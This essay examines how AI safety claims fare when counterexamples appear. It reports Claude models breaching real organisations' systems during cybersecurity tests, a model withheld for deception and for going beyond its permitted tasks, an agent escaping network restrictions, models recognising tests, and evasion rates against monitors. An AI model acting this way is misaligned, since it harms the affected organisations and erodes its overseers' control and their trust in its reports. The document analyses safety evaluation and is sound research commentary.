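The benchmark measures whether a model can tell tests from real use when asked. It doesn't show that a model does so unprompted, or acts on the answer. Some of the score may also come from clues that have little to do with testing, since the model that wrote a real-use transcript clearly affected how test-like it seemed. The researchers partly corrected for this.

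Other evidence comes closer to what happens in an audit. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions of its activations included the thought that the scenario seemed constructed to manipulate it. Signs that the model suspected a test became less frequent when the researchers made scenarios more realistic, and they appeared far more often in tests than in real use. Dubach reports that 26 percent of transcripts from one programming benchmark contained them, compared with under 1 percent of ordinary conversations.

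Nobody can check directly what a model believes, and the descriptions sometimes invent details. But independent measurements also indicate that models carry information about whether they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple statistical test on activations could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment. The model said so frequently that it was being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable and would not have counted a clean one as evidence.

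Recognising a test does appear to affect a model's behaviour. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened the activations associated with being tested, which changed the models' behaviour on safety tests. A model might behave better because it is being tested, which would make a clean audit less informative. It might also behave worse because it concludes that nothing in the scenario is real, which would cause false alarms.

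A clean audit can be much weaker evidence if the model might recognise that it is being tested. Suppose an audit catches 75 percent of hidden goals in models that believe its scenarios are real, but a particular model has an 80 percent chance of recognising the whole audit as a test, and would then show the auditors no sign of its goal. The detection rate for that model falls to 0.2 × 75 percent, or 15 percent. A clean audit then lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 10 percent to 8.6 percent, instead of 2.7 percent. More scenarios of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model would recognise those too. Methods that read activations or training data may be less affected, because they don't depend only on how the model chooses to act.

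Auditors can try to make their test scenarios more like real use. Anthropic gave an auditing agent real system prompts, tools and program code to build scenarios from, then showed another model one real and one artificial transcript and asked it to pick the real one. In scenarios that tempted the audited model to cheat on a programming task, the judge chose the artificial transcript 32.8 percent of the time, up from 4.6 percent without these materials. If the two were indistinguishable, it would do so about half the time. Realistic tools and code helped less in very high-stakes or implausible scenarios, because the task itself showed that it was a test. Those scenarios include many of the situations in which a hidden goal would do the most harm.

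## What happens to a safety verdict when a counterexample turns up?

When a test or an audit finds a failure, a literal "never" is false, and the developer has to decide what to claim instead. Mathematicians face the same decision when a conjecture turns out to have exceptions. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) uses an imaginary class arguing about a formula for solids with flat faces to study how mathematicians respond.

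### Lakatos's responses

The formula is Euler's. If a solid has V corners, E edges and F faces, then

V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so it satisfies the formula corners − edges + faces = 2. But the formula fails for some odd solids. Campbell's *Grappling with Monsters* lists some of them, including a small cube sitting on a larger one. If the small cube stands in the middle of the larger one's top, the solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, and 16 − 24 + 11 = 3.

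The class could surrender and stop claiming that the formula holds for all solids. It could deny that the double cube is a proper solid, which Lakatos called monster-barring. It could restrict the formula to fewer solids, which he called exception-barring, either by excluding known exceptions one at a time or by keeping only a group that looks safe, such as solids without dents. Or it could find the step in the proof that fails for the double cube and make that step a condition of the formula. He called this lemma-incorporation, because a lemma is an intermediate claim in a proof.

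Lemma-incorporation takes the most work, but it also explains the exception. The proof the class discusses involves drawing lines across the faces until every face is a triangle. It depends on each line cutting a face in two, which adds one edge and one face and leaves V − E + F unchanged. But on the double cube, the top of the larger cube is a ring around the smaller one. The first line from the ring's outer edge to its inner edge adds an edge but no face, so the total drops from 3 to 2. The repaired theorem therefore applies only to solids whose faces have no holes, a condition anyone can check before counting a solid's corners.

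*Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a blog post about Lakatos's method, quotes a further step from his later work: mathematicians should re-examine the results they had derived from the refuted conjecture.

Safety claims seldom have a proof, but they do rest on premises, and developers have used all of these responses when a system failed.

### A filter that was never supposed to pass an injury

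*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, would never fail at one task when in use. A language model trained on fan fiction continued short excerpts from stories, and a second model, the classifier, was meant to reject any continuation in which somebody got injured. The researchers repeatedly searched for injuries that the classifier had let through, added them to its training data and trained it again.

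Without the filter, about 2.4 percent of continuations described an injury, or 24,000 in a million. With a strict setting of the classifier, the rate fell to about 0.003 percent, or 30 in a million, close to the smallest rate the researchers could measure. The classifier had reached this level before the repeated searches began, and the extra training didn't noticeably change it. But the training did make failures harder to find on purpose. The average time contractors needed to find one rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a search tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

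A person could therefore still refute "never" in less than an hour, even though the classifier had made injuries about 800 times rarer.

Redwood's first announcement was more optimistic than these results justified. In it, Redwood pointed out that a contractor with the tool could find a failure for about $8, roughly a thousand times more cheaply than by reading random continuations. A reader objected that contractors without the tool would also do far better than random reading. Redwood then compared the two groups and found that the tool sped contractors up by less than a factor of two. It later added a note to the announcement saying that the tone had been too positive for such weak results.

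In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research acknowledged that it had fallen short of its aim of a system that "never produced injurious completions". It gave up the claim rather than trying to save it by restricting it to ordinary stories or narrowing the definition of injury. It also didn't make a second attempt, because the changes it wanted would have meant starting from scratch, and it expected to learn faster from simpler problems. Giving up the claim was relatively easy for Redwood, since the filter was a research project and no product depended on it.

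### The Go programs and their repairs

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained other programs to beat it. Their first successful program won under scoring rules designed for computers. Under the scoring people normally use, KataGo would have won the same games, and some Go players denied that these were real defeats.

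This was monster-barring, but the players had a point, because a claim about Go as people play it doesn't cover other scoring rules. The researchers modified KataGo to remove the dispute and trained a new opponent against it. The new opponent won under ordinary scoring too, by playing in one odd style, even when KataGo searched ten million steps before each move. One of the researchers then learned the style and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. After that, changing the scoring rules could not save the claim that KataGo never loses to a human.

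KataGo's developer tried to repair it by adding positions from such games to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the repaired versions. Against the version from December 2023, a newly trained opponent won 65 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from two of the new opponents. Another opponent then won 56 percent of games against the version from May 2024, even with 65,536 steps per move. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the amount of search differed. The researchers thought the added training made attacks more complicated and may have narrowed their range, but it hadn't eliminated the weakness.

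In Lakatos's terms, the developer was excluding exceptions one at a time. Each repair dealt with known examples, but there was no reason to believe the list of examples was complete. The successful opponents in both rounds used variants of the same style, which suggests that the repairs had not removed the underlying cause. Humans could also easily handle these positions correctly, so the failures didn't come from the difficulty of the game.

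The word "superhuman" had covered two claims, that KataGo beats the best humans in ordinary play and that it beats every human in every game. The first is still true, so the discovery matters little to a player who uses KataGo to study past games. But the second is false, which is a problem for anyone who relies on KataGo against an opponent who wants to exploit it.

### Three breaches during Anthropic's tests

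On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, involving three models and three organisations. The earliest dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

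The first of these runs would have disproved a claim that Claude models never break into real systems during tests. It is harder to decide whether the runs also count against a claim that the models are aligned, meaning that they act as their developer intends. Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs a test. The models were instructed to attack a fictional target and to assume that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. It could blame an assumption about the test instead of the claim under test, as Duhem and Quine would have expected.

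This explanation fits some of the incidents better than others. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered the same possibility but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A false belief that everything was simulated therefore can't fully explain what Opus 4.7 did. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 had fallen short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed, and that the line between operational failures and alignment failures isn't perfectly sharp.

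Because of the open connection, the premise that the test environment was sealed was false. A model can be tested safely without its usual safeguards only if that premise holds. Anthropic's response resembles lemma-incorporation. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It concluded that internet connections need careful checks before a test begins, and planned to monitor transcripts continuously and demand more assurance from its partners. It also searched old runs, taking Lakatos's further step of re-examining what had depended on the faulty premise.

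This repair doesn't cover another incident reported in the same weeks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own tests. AISI had given the model internet access deliberately, so an accidentally open connection can't explain what happened. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, most by Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If Anthropic claimed only that its models behave well in a properly sealed environment, the claim wouldn't cover these actions.

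Anthropic left the AISI incident out of its alignment assessment of the first three incidents and planned to assess it separately. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. This gives METR a chance to find failures that don't fit Anthropic's explanation.

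### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, is dated 24 July, the day Anthropic identified the three incidents. It says the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models will substantially contribute to a catastrophe is "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's stated reasons are that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than an earlier model with the same rating, its alignment properties were no more worrying, and it was not unusually good at acting covertly. The section on alignment risk doesn't discuss the incidents.

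A verdict of "very low risk" doesn't rule out all misbehaviour, so the failures that Anthropic already knew of in Opus 5 didn't overturn it. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, or fewer than 100 per million, the model had tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to gain access to a service illegitimately. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete its users' tasks, and that occasional actions of this kind were not a significant risk. The model also showed elevated signs of recognising tests, but Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had undermined the assessment.

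In August, Anthropic raised the rating one step, from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, keeps the new rating and explains that Anthropic had become more uncertain after "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic still believed that its arguments probably supported the lower rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the same view from the August report, that the arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

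It may seem odd to raise a rating while standing by the argument for the old one, but a simple calculation shows how this can be reasonable. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound, and an assessor would put it at 1 in 100 if it is not. With a 1 percent chance that the argument is unsound, the total risk is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002.

If an unexpected incident raises that chance to 5 percent, the total risk triples to about 0.0006, although the argument is the same and is still probably sound. These numbers are invented. Anthropic doesn't explain in the September card which part of its argument had become less certain.

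The structure of Anthropic's argument also makes a sudden reversal less likely. For example, when Anthropic wrote the August report, Mythos 5.1 had been used less inside the company than Mythos 5, which weakened some of the evidence about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thought this made little difference to two of its main claims, because several subclaims independently supported each. Such redundancy lowers ρ, as long as the subclaims don't share a flaw. Subclaims that depend on Anthropic noticing misbehaviour could share one, since the company didn't discover an April breach until July.

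An outsider can't easily judge whether one step was the right response, because neither card's section on alignment risk gives a probability that separates "very low" from "low", or the number of further incidents that would justify another step. The wording can also change when the judgement hasn't. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 from "low" to "very low" because the summary didn't match the main text.

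### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform, without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

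The reported reasons concern how often or how strongly the model misbehaved. None of the reports identifies a single decisive failure. None gives a maximum failure rate either, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI compared the model with a fixed number, its predecessor, or a more general standard. OpenAI had begun to release the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in September. If GPT-6.1 showed "higher levels" of deception, OpenAI had presumably seen some deception in GPT-6 Astra too and accepted it.

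Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* also reports a trade-off that Jain described. The new model was less likely to stop before finishing a task, but OpenAI found it hard to combine this persistence with respect for limits. OpenAI has withheld this version and plans to investigate what caused the decline while it keeps refining the model. Finding the cause would allow a more thorough repair than training against each known example.

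OpenAI applied a much stricter standard to a failure of containment. Earlier in September, one of its agents had got past the company's network restrictions. After this single escape, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The difference is reasonable because an agent outside its boundary can cause serious harm in a single run, and many other agents may get out the same way. An inaccurate report to a user is usually less dangerous, so how often it happens matters more.

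A company can also change the standard a model has to meet. OpenAI strengthened its alignment thresholds after the Hugging Face incident, and it set higher security requirements before restarting a large training run on 28 August. When a company raises its standards, a model can fail even though an equally safe one would have passed a few months earlier. To interpret the new verdict, an outsider needs to know whether the model, the standard or both have changed.

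### When narrowing a claim repairs it

None of the published verdicts from 2026 was a universal claim. Both "very low risk" and "meets the bar" allow for some failures, so Anthropic's rating moving only one step after an incident doesn't show that a universal claim would have survived it. These verdicts have a different weakness, because a developer that hasn't said what would change its rating can explain away one incident after another and keep the rating the same.

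A developer who wants to keep the word "never" in a safety claim usually has to narrow the range of requests the claim covers. Suppose a coding assistant inserts a vulnerability in its response to ten of a million test requests. The developer could exclude those ten requests, and the claim would then be true of the rest of the test. But another million requests would probably produce about ten new vulnerabilities, because the assistant hasn't changed.

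Now suppose that all ten failures occurred in requests about encryption, which make up 5 percent of the total. If failures were equally likely in every kind of request, the chance of this would be

0.05^10 ≈ 10^-13,

or about one in ten trillion. The developer would have good reason to exclude encryption and test the narrower claim on new requests. A single failure can't reveal such a pattern. Every request has a subject, a length, a programming language and a customer, so the developer can always find some small category that contains the one that failed. To justify excluding that category, the developer needs evidence of a cause, such as outdated encryption code in the training data.

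Whoever applies the narrower claim must also be able to tell whether a new request belongs to the domain before seeing the assistant's answer. Exclusions such as "no requests about encryption" and "no ring-shaped faces" meet this requirement. A domain defined as "requests that the assistant can handle safely" doesn't, because nobody can tell whether a request qualifies until they see whether the assistant fails. A claim that the assistant never fails on those requests is true by definition, so it gives a customer no protection.

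Sometimes a developer changes which system the claim covers, rather than which inputs. Anthropic's risk argument includes the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. On one test of whether a model can complete a hidden side task undetected, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic replied that it had also improved the monitor, a model that watches for such behaviour. Mythos 5.1 evaded the new monitor in 22 percent of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9 percent with it, compared with 15 percent for Mythos Preview against the older monitor. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at undermining the oversight of its time. That comparison is relevant to risk because the monitor is in use, but, as with the coding assistant and its filter, the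 claim is now about the model and the monitor together.

A precise and well-supported claim may also leave out the cases that caused concern. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in the three July incidents. If so, the incidents don't refute a claim about those products, the claim that matters to most customers. But the breaches happened during tests that Anthropic ran without those safeguards, and they affected real organisations. Anthropic therefore needs a separate claim about its tests, supported by evidence that the environments are sealed and that somebody is watching the runs.

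## Can the claim be restated so that one failure does not overturn it?

After a failure, a developer can keep the whole domain and allow a few failures in it, rather than narrowing the domain. The claim about the coding assistant could become "it inserts a vulnerability on fewer than 1 percent of requests". One vulnerable answer doesn't refute this claim, so it should have a lower ρ than "never", meaning that small errors about individual requests are amplified less in the verdict.

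### What tolerance buys

Suppose the claim covers n requests and allows up to k − 1 failures, so that the kth makes it false. If the assistant has no failures, a judge gets the verdict wrong only by mistaking at least k safe requests for failures. Every sensitive block therefore contains at least k requests. A block's weight counts towards each request in it, and no request may carry more than 1 in total, so k times the total weight is at most n. Spreading the weight evenly over all groups of k requests reaches this limit, which gives

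ρ = n/k.

If the claim says "never", k is 1 and ρ is n, as before. If it says "fewer than 1 percent", k is n/100, and ρ is 100 whether the list has a thousand requests or 10^470.

A claim that fewer than one request in a hundred fails is much easier to check than a claim that none ever does. If the first claim is false, about 300 random checks will find a failure 95 percent of the time. If the second is false because of a single failure in a list of a million requests, the same confidence could take three million random checks. The opponent in Li and colleagues' protocol would also choose requests at random.

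The benefit shrinks as the limit gets stricter, because ρ is 1 divided by the permitted failure rate. A limit of one in a million has a ρ of a million, so it is as fragile as the claim that a system never fails on a list of a million requests.

The assistant may also have some failures already. If there are j of them, and j is below k, the judge reverses a true verdict by wrongly adding only k − j more from the n − j safe requests:

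ρ = (n − j)/(k − j).

This formula matches Li and colleagues' examples, giving 4 when two thirds of the papers support a claim and 50 when 50 out of 99 do. If j is at least k, the claim is false, and the judge has to overlook at least j − k + 1 of the j failures to call the claim true. In that case, ρ = j/(j − k + 1). The table applies both formulas to a million requests with a limit of 1 percent.

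| Actual failures | "Fewer than 1 percent fail" | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | 100 |
| 5,000 | True | 199 |
| 9,000 | True | 991 |
| 9,999 | True | 990,001 |
| 10,000 | False | 10,000 |
| 10,100 | False | 100 |
| 20,000 | False | 2 |

With any cut-off, a few failures can change the verdict when the failure rate is close to the limit, but not when it is far away. "Never" sets the limit so low that even a model with no failures, the best possible result, is only one failure from it. By contrast, a developer who expects about 1,000 failures in a million and claims "fewer than 1 percent" has a ρ of only 111.

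It matters how the developer builds the tolerance into an argument with several levels. "Fewer than 1 percent fail in every one of ten batches" still requires all ten parts to be true, so its ρ at that level is again 10. The developer could instead allow one bad part in ten at each of the six levels. With no failures, each level then has a ρ of 5, and the total is 5^6, or 15,625, instead of a million. But 64 failures can make this claim false if they are spread out in the worst way, while 468,559 can leave it true if they are concentrated in a few batches. A customer who heard only that the claim tolerates some failures would probably not expect it to tolerate almost half.

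### When a thousand failures are acceptable

A failure rate of one in a million produces about 1,000 failures in a billion uses. If a typical vulnerability costs $5,000 to find and repair, the total is $5 million, which a company might accept for such a widely used product.

One expensive failure can greatly raise the total cost. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code in 2012 that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. If one of the assistant's 1,000 failures were this expensive, it would cost about 90 times as much as all the others together, but the failure rate would still be one in a million.

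In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. This depends on H, the most harm a single decision can do, and L, the number of decisions a system makes before its developer can retrain it on the results. The product H × L has to be small compared with everything at stake.

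If H is $5,000 and the developer retrains the assistant after every 1,000 answers, the assistant could do at most $5 million of damage before a correction, even if every answer was bad. With a billion answers between corrections, the maximum is $5 trillion. The same assistant can therefore be low-stakes or high-stakes depending on how quickly the developer responds.

Christiano's reason for studying low-stakes situations is that developers don't have to foresee every difficult input. When new kinds of request appear, the system may do badly for a while, but the developer trains it on them and it adapts. Under certain mathematical conditions, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than

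H × L × √T.

A hundred times as many decisions would then cause only about ten times the loss. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, although Christiano expects them to behave similarly. The argument also assumes that the training objective correctly distinguishes good decisions from bad ones. If it doesn't, even a low-stakes situation can be dangerous, because things can get worse in thousands of small steps that nobody understands.

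### A safety case that allows errors

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds a detailed argument on this idea. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre.

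The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, because training continues.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim could fail if the agent deliberately avoided strategies it didn't want training to reinforce. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule this out and call it a major gap. For the second claim, they compare the agent's answers with those of an imaginary complete debate, in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. This comparison requires stability, because real training would only approximate the complete debate. They leave the evidence for stability blank and expect it to be hard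 to show that human judges make few systematic errors.

The third claim relies on continued training. The developer would use debates to examine every answer and action while the agent is in use, and would retrain it at regular intervals. The agent would then be under the same pressure to be correct as before, even if its tasks changed. The limit ε is above ε′ because the agent could drift somewhat between updates.

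The fourth claim draws a conclusion about safety from an error rate. Buhl and colleagues suppose effective sabotage takes at least Z bad actions. Because they can't tell which errors the judges would miss, they assume every remaining error does as much harm as possible. They try to make Z large by having a separately trained copy of the model debate the finished paper several times. Developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

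The chance of sabotage depends heavily on Z. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 actions, where each action has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being bad, the agent averages one bad action. The chance of sabotage in that run is about one in nine million if sabotage takes ten bad actions, and 63 percent if it takes only one.

Buhl and colleagues develop this part of the argument only for false research papers. They leave for later the arguments about two other dangers, that the agent hides malicious code in its output or escapes from the datacentre. One successful action might be enough for an escape, so before the company can tolerate errors inside the datacentre, it needs to claim that the agent will almost never get out. The incidents of 2026 show how such a claim can fail. Anthropic's supposedly sealed tests had a working internet connection, and an OpenAI agent got past its network restrictions.

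### Errors that fall where they do most harm

The figure of one in nine million assumes that errors occur at random, but they may not, according to the 2025 research agenda of UK AISI's alignment team. Learning theory can guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, but it usually treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data. In the worst case for safety, an advanced model "could strategically control the failures".

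Suppose the agent makes no errors in nine runs out of ten and saves ten bad actions for the remaining run. It still averages one error per run, but it now sabotages 10 percent of runs instead of one in nine million. The stability measure gives the same figure. The claim "fewer than ten of 1,000 actions are bad" has a ρ of 100 when none is bad, and the largest possible chance of reversing it is

ρ × ε = 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

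The two agree because the definition of ρ allows errors to occur together. An average error rate therefore limits the chance of disaster, but the limit can be nearly a million times higher than the chance if errors were independent. If a single bad action is enough to cause disaster, ρ is 1,000 and the product is 1, so the average error rate puts no useful limit on the chance of disaster.

A developer can restrict what the agent may do so that no short series of actions causes a disaster. Buhl and colleagues' design includes a second copy of the model that answers developers' questions but can't run code, and resetting the datacentre is meant to stop errors from accumulating across runs. They acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same system. Restrictions also make an AI system less useful. Buhl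 and colleagues think that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be low-stakes, but that a carefully confined earlier system might be, and could research how to make later ones safe.

Another response is to rest the claim on several safeguards, so that it fails only if they all miss the same attack. If three safeguards each miss 1 percent of attacks independently, all three miss only one attack in a million. But if they miss the same attacks, the three together are no better than one. A model that can recognise those attacks could use only them, and the 1 percent measured on ordinary attacks would then not predict how often the safeguards fail. Repeated debates about one paper have this weakness if the same type of judge decides all of them.

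Correcting errors as they appear helps when the damage builds up slowly and someone can recognise it. In a more general version of their argument, Buhl and colleagues limit the total loss to something proportional to

H × L × √T + H × ε′ × T.

The first term comes from the time the system needs to adapt, and it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The second comes from errors that remain even after successful training, and it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. If ε′ is one in a million, a billion decisions will include about 1,000 errors, each of which could do harm H. Continued training removes none of these errors if the judges can't recognise them. It also comes too late if the first serious error disables the process meant to correct it.

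UK AISI also suggests averaging over many outputs, so that nobody acts on any single response. A random error would then rarely affect the result, but a model that makes the same deliberate error in most of its responses could still affect it. The agenda says high-stakes uses need more robust methods, since even one dishonest output could cause harm.

Buhl and colleagues hope to go further by debating proposed actions before the agent carries them out. If the debate caught an error, the only result would be a rejected proposal. They also think that a proof of a low error rate should make people more confident that a model isn't seriously misaligned, and that judges may be less likely to miss severe errors than trivial ones. Both ideas are plausible, but neither follows from a low average error rate. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

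### Acceptable risk and recorded doubts

Engineers in dangerous industries have long used safety claims that allow for failure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe" in a given context. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard and then to make it less likely or less harmful. They document the remaining, or residual, risk, and a designated risk owner decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. AI companies' safety policies have a similar aim, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as keeping risks "at an acceptable level".

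Feakins and colleagues think that developers of frontier AI have borrowed the name without enough of the method. They say these developers tend to call a system safe because they found no problem before release. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because test planes didn't crash. Their approach is also preferable for claims that allow some failures, because clean tests support a low failure rate on similar inputs, but only an account of how harm could occur can show whether the remaining failures would be tolerable. They mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced a model's rate of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent, and suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the model does in the remaining cases.

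This approach is hard to apply to the worst outcomes. Engineers combine the probability of harm with its severity, so if human extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes the risk infinite. The only acceptable claim would then be that extinction will never happen. Feakins and colleagues point to the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the risk's owner may accept it when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no cost is disproportionate when the harm is infinite. The principle helps only if someone treats the severity as finite, and the people who bear the risk may disagree with its owner about that. Even the example safety case that Feakins and colleagues give begins with the goal that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", which has the form of a universal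 claim.

Stating an explicit probability avoids a universal claim, but the probability needs a justification. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case for an invented company with a target of 1 in 10,000. The case also lists defeaters, which are doubts that could undermine the argument, and records how serious each one is and whether anyone has resolved it. One open defeater, rated moderate, is that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 target or assessed how confident the company should be in it. Another, rated high and also open, is that an AI system might act faster than its overseers can respond. Recording these doubts makes it harder to explain away a later incident that confirms one, but it doesn't resolve them.

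A single disaster is logically compatible with a risk of 1 in 10,000, but it can still overturn the claim in practice. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent sure that the risk is 1 in 10,000 and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is 1 in 10. After a disaster, the probability that the lower figure was right is

0.99 × 0.0001 / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 9 percent.

One vulnerable answer in 1,000 tests does not overturn the claim "fewer than 1 percent of requests fail", because an assistant with a failure rate well below that limit would often produce one. Allowing for some failures protects a claim from the failures it leads people to expect, but gives little protection to a claim that a disaster is very unlikely.

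An argument for acceptable risk can also depend on a universal premise, which a single case can refute. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. One premise was that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, so a misaligned AI system would need to be as stealthy as the best humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, written by six outside reviewers, cites two counterexamples that required no stealth, Knight Capital's trading failure and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

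DeepMind's safety case didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss falls short of that, but the CrowdStrike outage, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, exceeds it, and one counterexample is enough to overturn a universal claim. The reviewers conclude only that the argument hadn't established that severe harm requires stealth, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause such harm. They also recommend that a safety case specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid, since the argument depends on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers keep improving.
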